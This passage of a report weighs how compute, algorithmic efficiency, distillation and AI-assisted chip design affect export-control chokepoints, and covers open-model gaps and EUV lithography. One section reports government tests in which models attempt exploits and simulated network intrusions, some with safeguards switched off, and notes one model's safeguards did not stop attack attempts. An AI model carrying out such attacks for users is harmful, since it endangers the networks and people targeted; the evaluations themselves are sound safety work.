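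The result is sensitive to the inputs. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list has algorithmic efficiency rising tenfold a year when every stage of development is included. In the same test, that figure lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which the 9 per cent would exceed. But a survey of technical workers that they also cite found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, or between 2 and 4 per cent a point. The acceleration would sustain itself today only if both the pace of algorithmic progress and the gains engineers report are near the top of their ranges. Cunningham and colleagues add that the gain per point has been rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

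Tadepalli, at the research organisation GovAI, asks instead whether recent trends would produce such an acceleration if they continued. In his model, AI has to learn new research tasks quickly enough, and the work done per chip has to rise quickly enough. With a fixed number of chips, only more work per chip can add AI researchers, so he likens this increase to population growth. Each doubling of research effort has to at least double the work per chip. He estimates that it produces 1.07 doublings, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of his simulations.

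Tadepalli warns that the 49 per cent is not a probability, because he chose the inputs to span the published evidence. It probably also overstates the case for an explosion, since the model leaves out experiments and so ignores the possibility of a shortage of chips to run them. Survey respondents were more sceptical in August 2025, when METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey 8 AI experts and 10 people with strong forecasting records. Cunningham and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median forecaster gave 8 per cent. The sample was very small, and AI has improved a great deal since.

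Which chokepoint gains most depends on whether the loop sustains itself. If it does, progress can speed up without new chips, and the advantage goes to whoever already has data centres full of chips when it starts. If it does not, progress continues to need more chips every year, and the companies that make them keep their power for longer. Cunningham and colleagues describe a slower loop in which better AI earns more money, which buys more chips. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI, although investors have paid for much of the industry's expansion. The leading companies have also grown by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI expects that within a few years they may hold so much of the total that they can grow only as fast as chip factories do.

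### How far more computing power helps

IAPS goes further, arguing that compute has been important "on every margin discovered so far". Its evidence is that the link between training compute and performance has held for over a decade, that OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries, and that no company pursuing advanced AI has ever had enough compute. IAPS also disputes the claim that scarcity makes Chinese companies more innovative. It reasons that if having fewer chips were an advantage, countries would tax chip imports and companies would sell off their chips, and neither is happening.

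That reply refutes the idea that scarcity is good for a country but leaves open how much scarcity hurts. Companies keep buying chips, which shows that one more chip is worth its price to them, but not that the country with the most chips wins. IAPS itself says no one knows whether the link between compute and performance will last.

The spending figure also exaggerates the role of compute in research, because OpenAI's bill includes the chips that serve its customers. Cunningham and colleagues note that if a company spends its money sensibly, an input's share of the research budget shows how much research effort would grow with more of that input. They cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. On that figure, 10 per cent more staff would add about 3 per cent to research effort, and 10 per cent more compute would add at most 7 per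 cent. By this measure, compute matters about twice as much as people, rather than ten times as much.

Benchmark scores show diminishing returns to compute as well. On the slope Cunningham and colleagues use, ten times the training compute adds about 15 points to the Epoch index, roughly the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. The next 15 points would take ten times as much compute again. A state with a tenth of its rival's compute would be about 15 points behind, which is a serious handicap but far from being shut out.

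A modest difference in score can be worth a lot of labour. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates implying that 1 per cent more training compute is worth about as much as 1 to 2 per cent more copies of the same model. If A had ten times B's compute for both training and running models, its AI workforce would be worth roughly 100 to 900 times B's, rather than ten times. This range is rough because the estimates are old and combine two studies of different tasks. But if people still had to do half of the research tasks, and both states had the 100,000 human researchers of the earlier example, an AI workforce worth 900 times B's would give A only about three times B's research effort.

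## Whether better algorithms and copied models can replace chips

A state that cannot buy enough chips can try to use more efficient algorithms, which need less computing power to train a model to a given level of performance. Algorithmic efficiency improves every year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives an example from image recognition. Training a program to label 93 per cent of the pictures in a standard test correctly cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Part of the saving came from hardware, as the computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and the rest came from better methods, which halved the computing power needed about every nine months. An export ban keeps the better hardware out of a country, but its developers can still learn better methods from published papers or new employees.

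Language models have become cheaper to train in a similar way. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes the main changes. Developers moved from an older kind of neural network, the LSTM, to the transformer, which gains more from each increase in computing power. They found a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. They also put far more work into the text, filtering out junk and adding examples written by other models. Better data may account for most of the savings, though the evidence is patchy.

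### How fast the requirement falls

The standard estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which found that the computing power needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a nearly threefold drop each year. A 2025 study listed in Epoch AI's survey of estimates found a sixfold yearly drop. The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Using models from 2023 to 2025, it measured how quickly the smallest amount of computing power used to reach each level of capability fell. The median drop was 16-fold a year. Weighting the levels by the author's judgement raised the estimate to 60-fold.

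Suppose state B has a tenth of the computing power that state A used to train its best model. If the requirement falls threefold a year, B's chips will go as far after one year as three-tenths of A's do today, and after two years as far as nine-tenths. B reaches A's present level after about 2.1 years. In general:

years to reach A's present level = ln(10) ÷ ln(yearly factor)

| Basis of the estimate | Yearly factor | Years B needs |
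|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 | 2.1 |
| 2025 study in Epoch AI's survey | 6 | 1.3 |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 0.8 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 0.6 |

The yearly factors are very uncertain. The 95 per cent interval around the threefold estimate runs from 1.5 to 64, partly because companies rarely disclose how much computing power they used. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that comparing individual models can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the computing power. Extrapolating from that pair would imply that the computing power needed for training falls by a factor of 244 million every year. Epoch AI's survey gives a guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. On that range, B's wait could be from seven months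 to more than three years.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some new methods help large training runs more than small ones, whereas the table assumes they help both equally. In its experiments, the LSTM needed about 6 times as much computing power as the transformer at one scale, and 26 times as much when the experiment was 30 times larger. The paper concludes that the move to transformers and the rebalancing of model size and data could account for most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023. If so, the leading companies became more efficient largely because they were training ever larger models, and a state limited to few chips would benefit less from the same methods.

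However, the experiments were tiny, and the paper extrapolates from them by a factor of about 100,000. Epoch AI also points out that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

### Why the holder of more chips stays ahead

By the time B reaches A's present level, A will have advanced further. Pilz, Heim and Brown made this point in 2023 by separating two effects of efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance each year, which also helps the largest spender. They imagine a new ability that at first only a company with an enormous budget can train into a model. After a few years of better methods, a firm with a moderate budget can do the same, and later an individual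 can, but by then the largest company has models that can do more.

If both states' computing power grows at the same rate, B would eventually get everything A has, but after a constant delay. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses an estimate that the computing power behind notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. If efficiency also improves threefold a year, A improves as if its computing power were growing 12-fold a year, and a tenfold shortage puts B 11 months behind. If efficiency improves 16-fold a year, the delay is under seven months.

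How much the delay matters depends on the task. Pilz and colleagues note that performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy by the early 2000s, so a better one adds almost nothing and latecomers can catch up. Much office work may be similar. Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026) that using frontier AI for everyday work was like "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods", and that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less. In share trading, by contrast, a slightly better program can take most of the profit. Cyberattack and defence are probably more like trading than reading digits, so an export ban that delays a rival by a year could still matter there.

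Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, argues that the best closed models (those that only their developers can run) keep making more valuable tasks possible, which keeps open models "in a state of perpetual catch-up".

### How methods and models spread

The worked example assumes that A's methods reach B, but methods have become harder to obtain from other companies. In 2019 OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2, but in 2023 it disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4. Pilz and colleagues thought that by 2023 efficiency gains were spreading mainly when employees changed companies. Epoch AI doubts that these moves favour companies with few chips, because researchers move in both directions and the richest companies pay the most. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

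Developers can also reconstruct a method once they know that it works. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (a model trained to work through a problem before answering), several other companies followed within months, some using several times less computing power for training. Reconstruction still takes chips and time, and the leader moves further ahead during a new training run, which might last three months. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, so copying has evidently not removed their need for research.

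Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it without having to train a model themselves. They still need chips to run it, and more chips to run many copies. The supply of open models also depends on companies' decisions, which change. Baidu switched to open releases after DeepSeek's success, while Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed ones. Open releases help the leading companies as well as the poorer side, since the leading companies can study them too.

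Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, gives companies with few chips a clearer advantage. Epoch AI reports that about four billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese company's first reasoning model, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Smaller models distilled from R1 kept more of its ability in mathematics than in science. R1 scored 97 per cent on a set of mathematics problems and 72 per cent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, while a distilled model with less than a twentieth as many active parameters scored 84 and 34 per cent.

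Epoch guesses that distillation reduces the computing power needed for a broad range of abilities by a factor of several, but less than ten. Distilled models tend to be weaker at recalling facts, and learning to reason across many situations usually also requires large-scale training by trial and error. Distillation also needs a model to copy. The leading companies could keep their best models to themselves or to selected customers, so a state that relied on copying them would depend on foreign models instead of foreign chips.

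### How far open and Chinese models trail

Most published estimates of the gap measure how long ago the leading models were as good as the follower's are now. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this from a forecast of how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The 2.1 years in the worked example is such a forecast, so it does not contradict a measured gap of a few months.

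In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were four months behind closed ones. For each day since the start of the year, it took the best open model and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The gap grows to six months if the open model must score strictly higher than the earlier leading model. Epoch warns that both figures may be too low, because companies do not always release their best models and open models tend to do worse on private tests. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although it notes that outside companies hosting the open models may run them badly, which would exaggerate the difference.

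Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test these models. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), AISI tested two Chinese models on 70 short hacking tasks and on attacks against several simulated networks. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks. In a long attack on a simulated company network, it matched a closed model released almost seven months before it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has the newest figure for cyber capabilities, which is for GLM-5.3 in October.

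| Tester and date | What it measured | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open models on general benchmarks | 3 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on a suite of benchmarks | about 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open models on general benchmarks | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks | 6 to 7 |

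These gaps are mostly shorter than the 7 to 11 months that the earlier arithmetic gives for a tenfold shortage of computing power. Copying probably accounts for some of the difference. The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which corresponds to about 3.4 times less computing power on the slope that Cunningham and colleagues use. The developers of open models had closer to ten times less, so they reached their scores with about a third of the computing power that the slope implies. That is in line with Epoch's guess about distillation. Tuning models to do well on public benchmarks would also raise their scores, but without making them as useful.

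AISI found that the gap between open and closed models, which was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, had since narrowed. It tested the open models before any of them had a chance to match the jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026, and it does not claim that the next open models will match it.

Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, offers partial evidence on whether better algorithms and copied models can replace chips. Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026, and TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the company later released the weights. According to Axios, it rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks, ten weeks after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had estimated that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities.

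*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a much larger gap. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, K3 scored 32 per cent, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24 per cent. K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, and the two best closed models did so six and seven times.

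These results cover only cyber capabilities, and the agencies call them preliminary. K3's overall cyber score is based only on ExploitBench, so its margin of error is wider than other models'. The simulated network had no defenders. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For an attacker without special access, the gap between K3 and the American models might therefore be smaller than in these tests.

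### Two readings of DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, more than two years after the United States first restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and it came close to OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, roughly a tenth of Epoch's speculative figure for o1. R1 is the obvious evidence for the view that the controls failed. Later Chinese models have stayed within months of the frontier and cost far less to use. In AISI's tests, an attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at advertised prices. Scarcity may even have helped, since Epoch suggests that companies short of chips take bigger risks on untested methods that could save computing power.

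The opposite reading is that Chinese developers are good at using few chips and would do better with more. Epoch AI argues that export controls and weaker domestic chips are holding them back, and notes that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu together. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. He did not blame chips in that remark, but Epoch connects the remark to chips.

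DeepSeek's own models fit this reading better than the idea that chips no longer matter. In Epoch AI's data, the May 2025 version of R1 and December's V3.2 used almost the same training compute, 4.0 and 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, but the score on the Epoch index rose from 142.2 to 146.5. On Cunningham and colleagues' slope, that implies an efficiency gain of about 3.6-fold a year, close to the standard estimate, although the margins of error on the two scores overlap. OpenAI used an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-5, about 16 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3.2. DeepSeek may have chosen to train small models, but a shortage of chips would produce the same pattern.

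The controls did not stop China from building strong models. Whether they stopped it from leading depends on what its developers would have done with more chips, which nobody can observe. Epoch AI expects the gap not to narrow much over the next two or three years, as American companies fill new data centres with millions of chips. After that, the gap depends on smuggling, renting foreign computing power and China's own chip production. The general gap widened only from three months to four between October 2025 and May 2026, which is too small a change to settle the argument.

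### If AI does the research

Automated research could speed up the spread of methods, because an AI system that can do research can also reconstruct a competitor's method from a short public description. It could also slow the spread if methods now spread mainly through employees changing companies, because discoveries that AI systems make inside one company would have fewer ways to reach competitors. Large developers can also run more AI systems as researchers than their rivals can, and Pilz and colleagues suggested in 2023 that this might further improve the large developers' efficiency.

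Suppose AI raises A's algorithmic progress from threefold to 30-fold a year for six months. If B learns none of A's discoveries, A's methods improve 5.5-fold in that time and B's only 1.7-fold, so B's tenfold handicap grows to about 32-fold. At threefold a year, B would then need 3.1 years to reach the level A had reached. If B learns of every discovery immediately and the faster pace continues, it needs eight months.

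Chips would matter much less if AI's improvements to its own software became self-sustaining, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt this is happening yet. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that hardware constraints would then not stop AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly. A state with a modest stock of chips could start the process itself if it had a good enough model. But a University of Chicago team reports in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that developers historically needed large amounts of computing power to develop and validate the biggest algorithmic advances, and could not simply scale them up from small versions. If that pattern holds, a state with few chips could not discover such methods, although it could use them once someone else had run the experiments.

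A finished model can be stolen even if the methods used to build it stay secret. Pilz and colleagues expect rival states to try to steal the parameters of the most capable systems, and an automated researcher would be an especially attractive target. If B stole A's model, it would immediately have the same researcher, but with a tenth of A's chips it could run only a tenth as many copies.

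## How AI changes chip design and the software that ties users to one supplier

A state that cannot buy enough accelerators could try to design its own. AI might help with this sooner than with anything else in the supply chain, because accelerator designs and EDA software consist of knowledge and code, and AI systems already write code well. Companies that have built their programs on CUDA, the platform for writing software for Nvidia's chips, find it expensive to switch suppliers. Because CUDA is also code, it might be among the first chokepoints that AI makes easier to replace.

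### Where AI works in chip design

Engineers start with the architecture, deciding how many computing units and how much memory the chip will have and how to connect them. They then describe the logic in a specialised programming language, stating what each circuit does on every tick of the chip's clock. In verification, they simulate this description and try to prove that it does what the specification requires. In physical layout, the last stage, software converts the logic into circuit components, places them and draws the wires between them. The finished file then goes to the foundry.

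AI agents have advanced furthest in writing and verifying the logic, because logic descriptions and the programs that test them are text. Reported gains vary widely. According to *Cadence tuo tekoälyagentit sirujen suunnitteluun*, an article in the Finnish electronics magazine ETN, the chip company Altera used Cadence's agent to cut verification work on some blocks to about a tenth. Tenstorrent, another chip designer, sped up one kind of verification as much as fourfold in a three-month trial. Fujitsu reported a gain of only 10 to 30 per cent in writing logic with an agent from Synopsys, according to ETN's *AI-agentti vie suunnittelun RTL-tasolta valmiiksi piiriksi*. Synopsys itself claims a speedup of up to 50-fold in one workflow. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) notes that all the speed figures come from the vendors or their customers, who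 often measured different things against different baselines.

Academic tests are narrower. Ding, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?*, had agents design circuits for 11 tasks. When agents started from a higher-level description and then refined the logic, their designs ran 2.6 times as fast on average as when they wrote the logic directly. This compares two ways of using AI, so it doesn't show how either would do against experienced engineers. In chip architecture, *Beacon* (2026) uses a team of language-model agents to search for good combinations of hardware settings for accelerators assembled from several smaller chips.

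Layout seems harder for language models. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026) gave 11 leading models 353 layout tasks and found that they understood the concepts much better than they could do the work with real tools. *NL2GDS* (2026) turns a plain-language description into a layout file using open-source tools, whereas earlier systems stopped at the logic.

Speeding up one step of chip design, even greatly, may not shorten the whole project much. Suppose, for illustration, that a chip takes 100 weeks: 10 for architecture, 15 for writing the logic, 40 for verification, 20 for layout, and 15 for making and testing the first chips. If AI wrote the logic 50 times as fast, the project would still take about 85 weeks. If AI also made verification four times as fast, it would take about 55.

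*Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) adds that agents can produce more candidate designs than engineers and their tools can check, so the number of accepted changes may even fall. An agent that misreads the specification may also write tests that confirm the misreading. Such mistakes are costly because a corrected version of the chip has to be manufactured. In a vendor-sponsored survey from 2024 that Wang cites, only 14 per cent of chip projects worked in their first manufactured version, and 75 per cent ran late.

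### The AlphaChip dispute

The longest-running argument about AI in chip design is over one part of layout, placing large blocks such as memories. In June 2021, Google researchers published a method in *Nature* that learned this task by trial and error. The system, which they later named AlphaChip, placed one block at a time on a grid. It learned from a score at the end of each attempt, based on estimated wire length, crowding of components and congestion of the wiring. The researchers claimed that in under six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than human ones on all key measures.

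Others at Google disagreed, claiming in a 2022 study that a well-tuned version of simulated annealing did better. This decades-old method makes random changes to a layout, keeps those that improve it and, early on, accepts some that make it worse so that it doesn't get stuck. Google declined to publish the study after an internal committee found that the experiments did not support its conclusions.

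In 2023 a team at the University of California, San Diego, reported its attempt to reproduce Google's method. According to Communications of the ACM, human experts and simulated annealing beat the method in most of the cases tested.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) defended AlphaChip in *That Chip Has Sailed*. They objected that the San Diego team had removed AlphaChip's main advantage by skipping pre-training, in which the system practises on other chip blocks. They also objected that the team had used 26 processes instead of 512 to collect experience, stopped training too early and tested on older chip technologies. They reported that Google had used 10 AlphaChip layouts in one generation of its accelerator, the TPU, and 25 in a generation two years later. In a blind internal comparison in 2020, AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, but the software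 licences forbade them to publish such comparisons. *Nature* investigated the original AlphaChip paper from September 2023 to April 2024, let it stand and published an addendum in September 2024.

The San Diego team then repeated its tests with these objections in mind and posted the results in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, extensively revised in 2025). The team started from Google's released pre-trained model, doubled the recommended training, used 256 processes to collect training data and added designs in 7-nanometre technology. The table shows results for one of the 7-nanometre designs, a four-core processor. The timing shortfall adds up how late signals arrive, so lower is better. To compare computing use, the team counted one graphics processor as ten ordinary processors, as in Google's paper.

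| Method | Wire length (metres) | Timing shortfall (nanoseconds) | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 8.9 | 1,449 | about 19,600 |
| Simulated annealing | 7.3 | 425 | about 780 |
| RePlAce, an academic tool | 6.7 | 590 | 0.2 |
| Cadence's commercial tool | 6.1 | 240 | about 5 |
| Human experts | 6.5 | 357 | – |

AlphaChip did better in another comparison, which covered nine combinations of design and technology. It had a smaller timing shortfall than simulated annealing in six, though its wires were longer in seven. Cadence's tool gave the shortest wires in eight.

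Google has used AlphaChip in several generations of chips, which is reasonable evidence that the method is useful to Google, a company that can practise on its own accelerators and has a lot of money at stake in their quality. This use doesn't show that the method beats other tools, and outsiders can't check because the designs are secret. One critic, Madden, told Communications of the ACM that Google could settle the matter by running the public benchmarks itself. Cheng and colleagues knew of no published outside reproduction as of November 2025. On the public evidence, a state that wanted good layouts would have been better off with Cadence's software.

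Goldie and Mirhoseini have since left Google and founded Ricursive Intelligence, which wants AI to design chips and to improve with each one. Ricursive Intelligence (2026) announced in January that it had raised $300 million at a valuation of $4 billion, with Nvidia's venture arm among the investors. Other start-ups have raised less, such as Cognichip with $33 million in 2025. In October, Goldie described a future in which designing a chip takes a week instead of six months to two years, according to Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026). Ricursive optimises a whole chip at once instead of dividing it into dozens of blocks, as is usual. According to CIOL's *Ricursive's $4B Valuation Tests Investor Faith in AI-Designed Chips*, the company had no commercial chip at the time of the funding, and its case rested mostly on its founders' earlier work.

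### Design software as a chokepoint

AI agents have so far made EDA software more useful without replacing it. Cadence's agent reads a specification, divides up the work, and calls Cadence's existing programs to do and check it. Tom's Hardware describes the same process at all three big vendors, in which a language model proposes a change and an established program checks whether it is acceptable. The language model is easier to swap than the established program. Cadence's system runs with models from Nvidia or OpenAI, and Synopsys lets customers connect their own. Frontier model use is also spread across about a dozen providers and is less concentrated than design software, with a concentration index near 1,150 in Akimitsu's data compared with 2,030.

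In May 2025 the US government told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA to stop selling chip design software to China without a licence, and in early July the companies announced that it had lifted the restriction. A similar order today would also deny Chinese customers the vendors' AI agents, which are of little use without the software. It would be much harder to deny them general AI help with chip design, because they can download open-weight models that trail the best closed ones by months.

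China could also use AI to write its own design software. It already has a domestic vendor, Empyrean, whose chairman said in September that its agent had cut a layout task from four weeks to one. Like the American figures, this one is unverified.

A chip design program has to predict how circuits will behave when a particular factory makes them, so writing the code is only part of building one. ETN's *AI-agenter tar hand om chipprojektet* (2026) reports that Synopsys and Intel's foundry business are working together to certify AI-driven design software for Intel's forthcoming manufacturing process. A new vendor needs the same cooperation from a foundry, including its measurements of real chips. Chinese foundries could provide this for their own processes, but TSMC has little reason to help a competitor of its American partners. AI could therefore weaken the hold of established EDA suppliers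 over chips made in China well before it does so for chips made in Taiwan.

### Moving programs off Nvidia's chips

Most AI developers write in general frameworks such as PyTorch, which translate their instructions for whatever chip they are using. The parts of a program that need to run fastest are kernels, small programs that run directly on the accelerator, and engineers write them in CUDA for Nvidia's chips. *CUDA-LLM* (2025) explains that kernels are hard to move to other chips because their speed depends on how a particular chip groups and schedules calculations and reads memory. A literal translation can therefore give the right answer but run slowly. *HPCTransCompile* (2025) adds that existing methods for moving CUDA programs often need manual work.

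Coding agents reduce the work of rewriting software for a rival's chips, and the effect on smaller customers could be large. Suppose a company spends $10 million a year on Nvidia's chips, and a rival offers equally capable ones for 20 per cent less. Switching would save $2 million a year. If rewriting the software costs $20 million, the company needs ten years to recover the cost, and the chips will be obsolete long before then. If agents reduce the cost to $2 million, it needs one year. A company spending $1 billion a year would save $200 million a year and could afford to rewrite the software without AI.

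But the saving depends on the rewritten code being fast as well as correct. If the code runs 20 per cent slower than it should, the company needs 25 per cent more of the cheaper chips, and the saving disappears.

The best measured results are for writing CUDA code, which helps Nvidia. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) trained a small language model to turn PyTorch programs into CUDA kernels. The model succeeded in at least one of five attempts on 83 per cent of the 250 programs in the KernelBench test. An engineer would have to fix the remaining 43 or so by hand. *CUDA Agent* (2026), published five months earlier, reported that kernels from previous AI systems were not competitive with those from torch.compile, an automatic optimiser that comes with PyTorch.

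The evidence that language models can move code away from Nvidia is much weaker. *HPCTransCompile* described this use of them as underexplored, especially for fast code. Because matching programs for CUDA and other platforms are scarce, the project used an existing compiler to generate them as training data. Even a high score on single kernels would be weak evidence that a model could move a complete AI system to AMD's or Huawei's chips, because hundreds of kernels have to work together and a slow one can hold up the rest.

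These methods should work for other chips, given enough examples and a machine to test the results on. The small model that scored 83 per cent started out as Qwen-3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so export controls would not stop a Chinese laboratory from training a similar one for Huawei's chips. I expect porting to become much cheaper, but the published measurements do not yet show this.

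### Whether design chokepoints weaken first

Cheaper porting could weaken Nvidia's leverage over its buyers. If accelerators make up a tenth of a buyer's costs and Nvidia supplies 86 per cent of them, the leverage formula implies that losing Nvidia would raise the buyer's total costs by about 10 per cent when the elasticity of substitution is 3. If cheaper porting raised the elasticity to 7, the increase would fall to about 3 per cent.

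The US government would lose much less. Like Nvidia, AMD is American and relies on TSMC, so an export ban can cover both companies, and being able to switch between them does not protect a buyer from such a ban. China gains only to the extent that software becomes easier to move from American accelerators to Chinese ones.

The leading chip designers also get better design tools. Nvidia and Qualcomm are already testing Cadence's agent, and Nvidia has engineers, past designs and test results that can help it get more out of the agent. AI could narrow the gap in design skill if the leaders are close to the limit of what a given manufacturing process allows, because followers then have more room to improve. Otherwise, it may speed up both sides equally.

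A country with an excellent design still needs a factory to make it. Under the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to foreign goods made with American technology, the US government can stop TSMC from manufacturing advanced chips for Chinese designers. Good design can partly make up for a worse factory. A new layout that doubles the work a chip does is worth as much as doubling the number of chips. Goldie makes roughly this case for Ricursive, arguing that more efficient chips would make better use of scarce wafers and factories.

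She also expects faster design to lead to custom chips for many uses that don't justify the expense today. Those chips would also need manufacturing capacity. If many more companies could design a competitive accelerator, they would compete for TSMC's production capacity, and some of the bargaining power that Nvidia lost would pass to TSMC and its suppliers.

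## How AI could help a country make the chips it is denied

Chinese chip designers who cannot use TSMC depend on factories at home, and ASML says it has never sold an EUV machine to China. AI could help Chinese engineers build their own EUV machine or get better chips out of the machines they already have.

Both are harder than copying a design. A copied design file works as well as the original, but a factory has to get the same result on every wafer, with settings that suit its own machines. According to *DML–LLM Hybrid Architecture for Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Sensor-Rich Industrial Systems*, a batch of wafers goes through 200 to 500 steps for older chips (40 nanometres and above) and may go through 1,000 to 2,000 for chips at 16 nanometres and below. If each of 1,000 steps ruined one chip in a thousand, about 37 per cent of the chips would work, compared with about 90 per cent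 if each step ruined one in ten thousand. Engineers call this percentage the yield, and raising it takes up much of the effort of starting a new manufacturing process.

### How an EUV machine makes and focuses its light

To print a circuit, a chipmaker coats the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that hardens or softens where light hits it, and projects the pattern onto it. It then washes away the soft parts, etches the material underneath and starts again with the next layer. Finer patterns need light of a shorter wavelength. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the older kind, use light of 193 nanometres, and EUV machines use 13.5.

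No ordinary lamp gives enough light at 13.5 nanometres. The machine instead fires a laser at tiny droplets of molten tin, as Dylan describes in *Challenges to Chokepoints*. It hits 50,000 droplets a second, each with two pulses. The first pulse flattens the droplet. The second heats it to about 220,000 degrees Celsius and turns it into plasma, a gas of charged particles, which gives off EUV light.

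Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has hundreds of layers, each a few nanometres thick. Every boundary between layers reflects a little light, and the layers are spaced so that these reflections reinforce one another. One mirror collects the light from the plasma, others send it to the mask, which carries the circuit pattern, and the last ones shrink the image onto the wafer. Even a good mirror reflects only about 70 per cent of EUV light, so less than 3 per cent is left after ten reflections. The source therefore has to be extremely bright, and tin debris from the plasma must not dirty the mirrors.

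The light source for an EUV machine has over 450,000 components. Only Cymer, ASML's subsidiary in California, can build it, and Cymer depends on lasers from the German company Trumpf. Only Zeiss, another German company, makes the mirrors. Nobody competes with Cymer or Zeiss, partly because the market is small. ASML makes about 70 EUV machines a year, at roughly $250 million each according to TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'*, and a second mirror maker would have to recover an enormous development cost from a share of those sales. Politics also limited competition. An American consortium developed much of the early technology, and trade tensions with Japan kept Nikon and Canon out of it. ASML got a licence, then bought the leading American lithography company, and became the only lithography firm with access to the American patents.

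EUV lithography also took more than 30 years to go from first results to commercial use. According to ASML's *Making EUV*, the Japanese researcher Hiroo Kinoshita presented his first results in 1986 to a highly sceptical audience. Commercial use began in 2019. Canon has tried to avoid the need for EUV by stamping patterns onto wafers instead of projecting them, but the stamps wear out too quickly.

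### How engineers find a recipe

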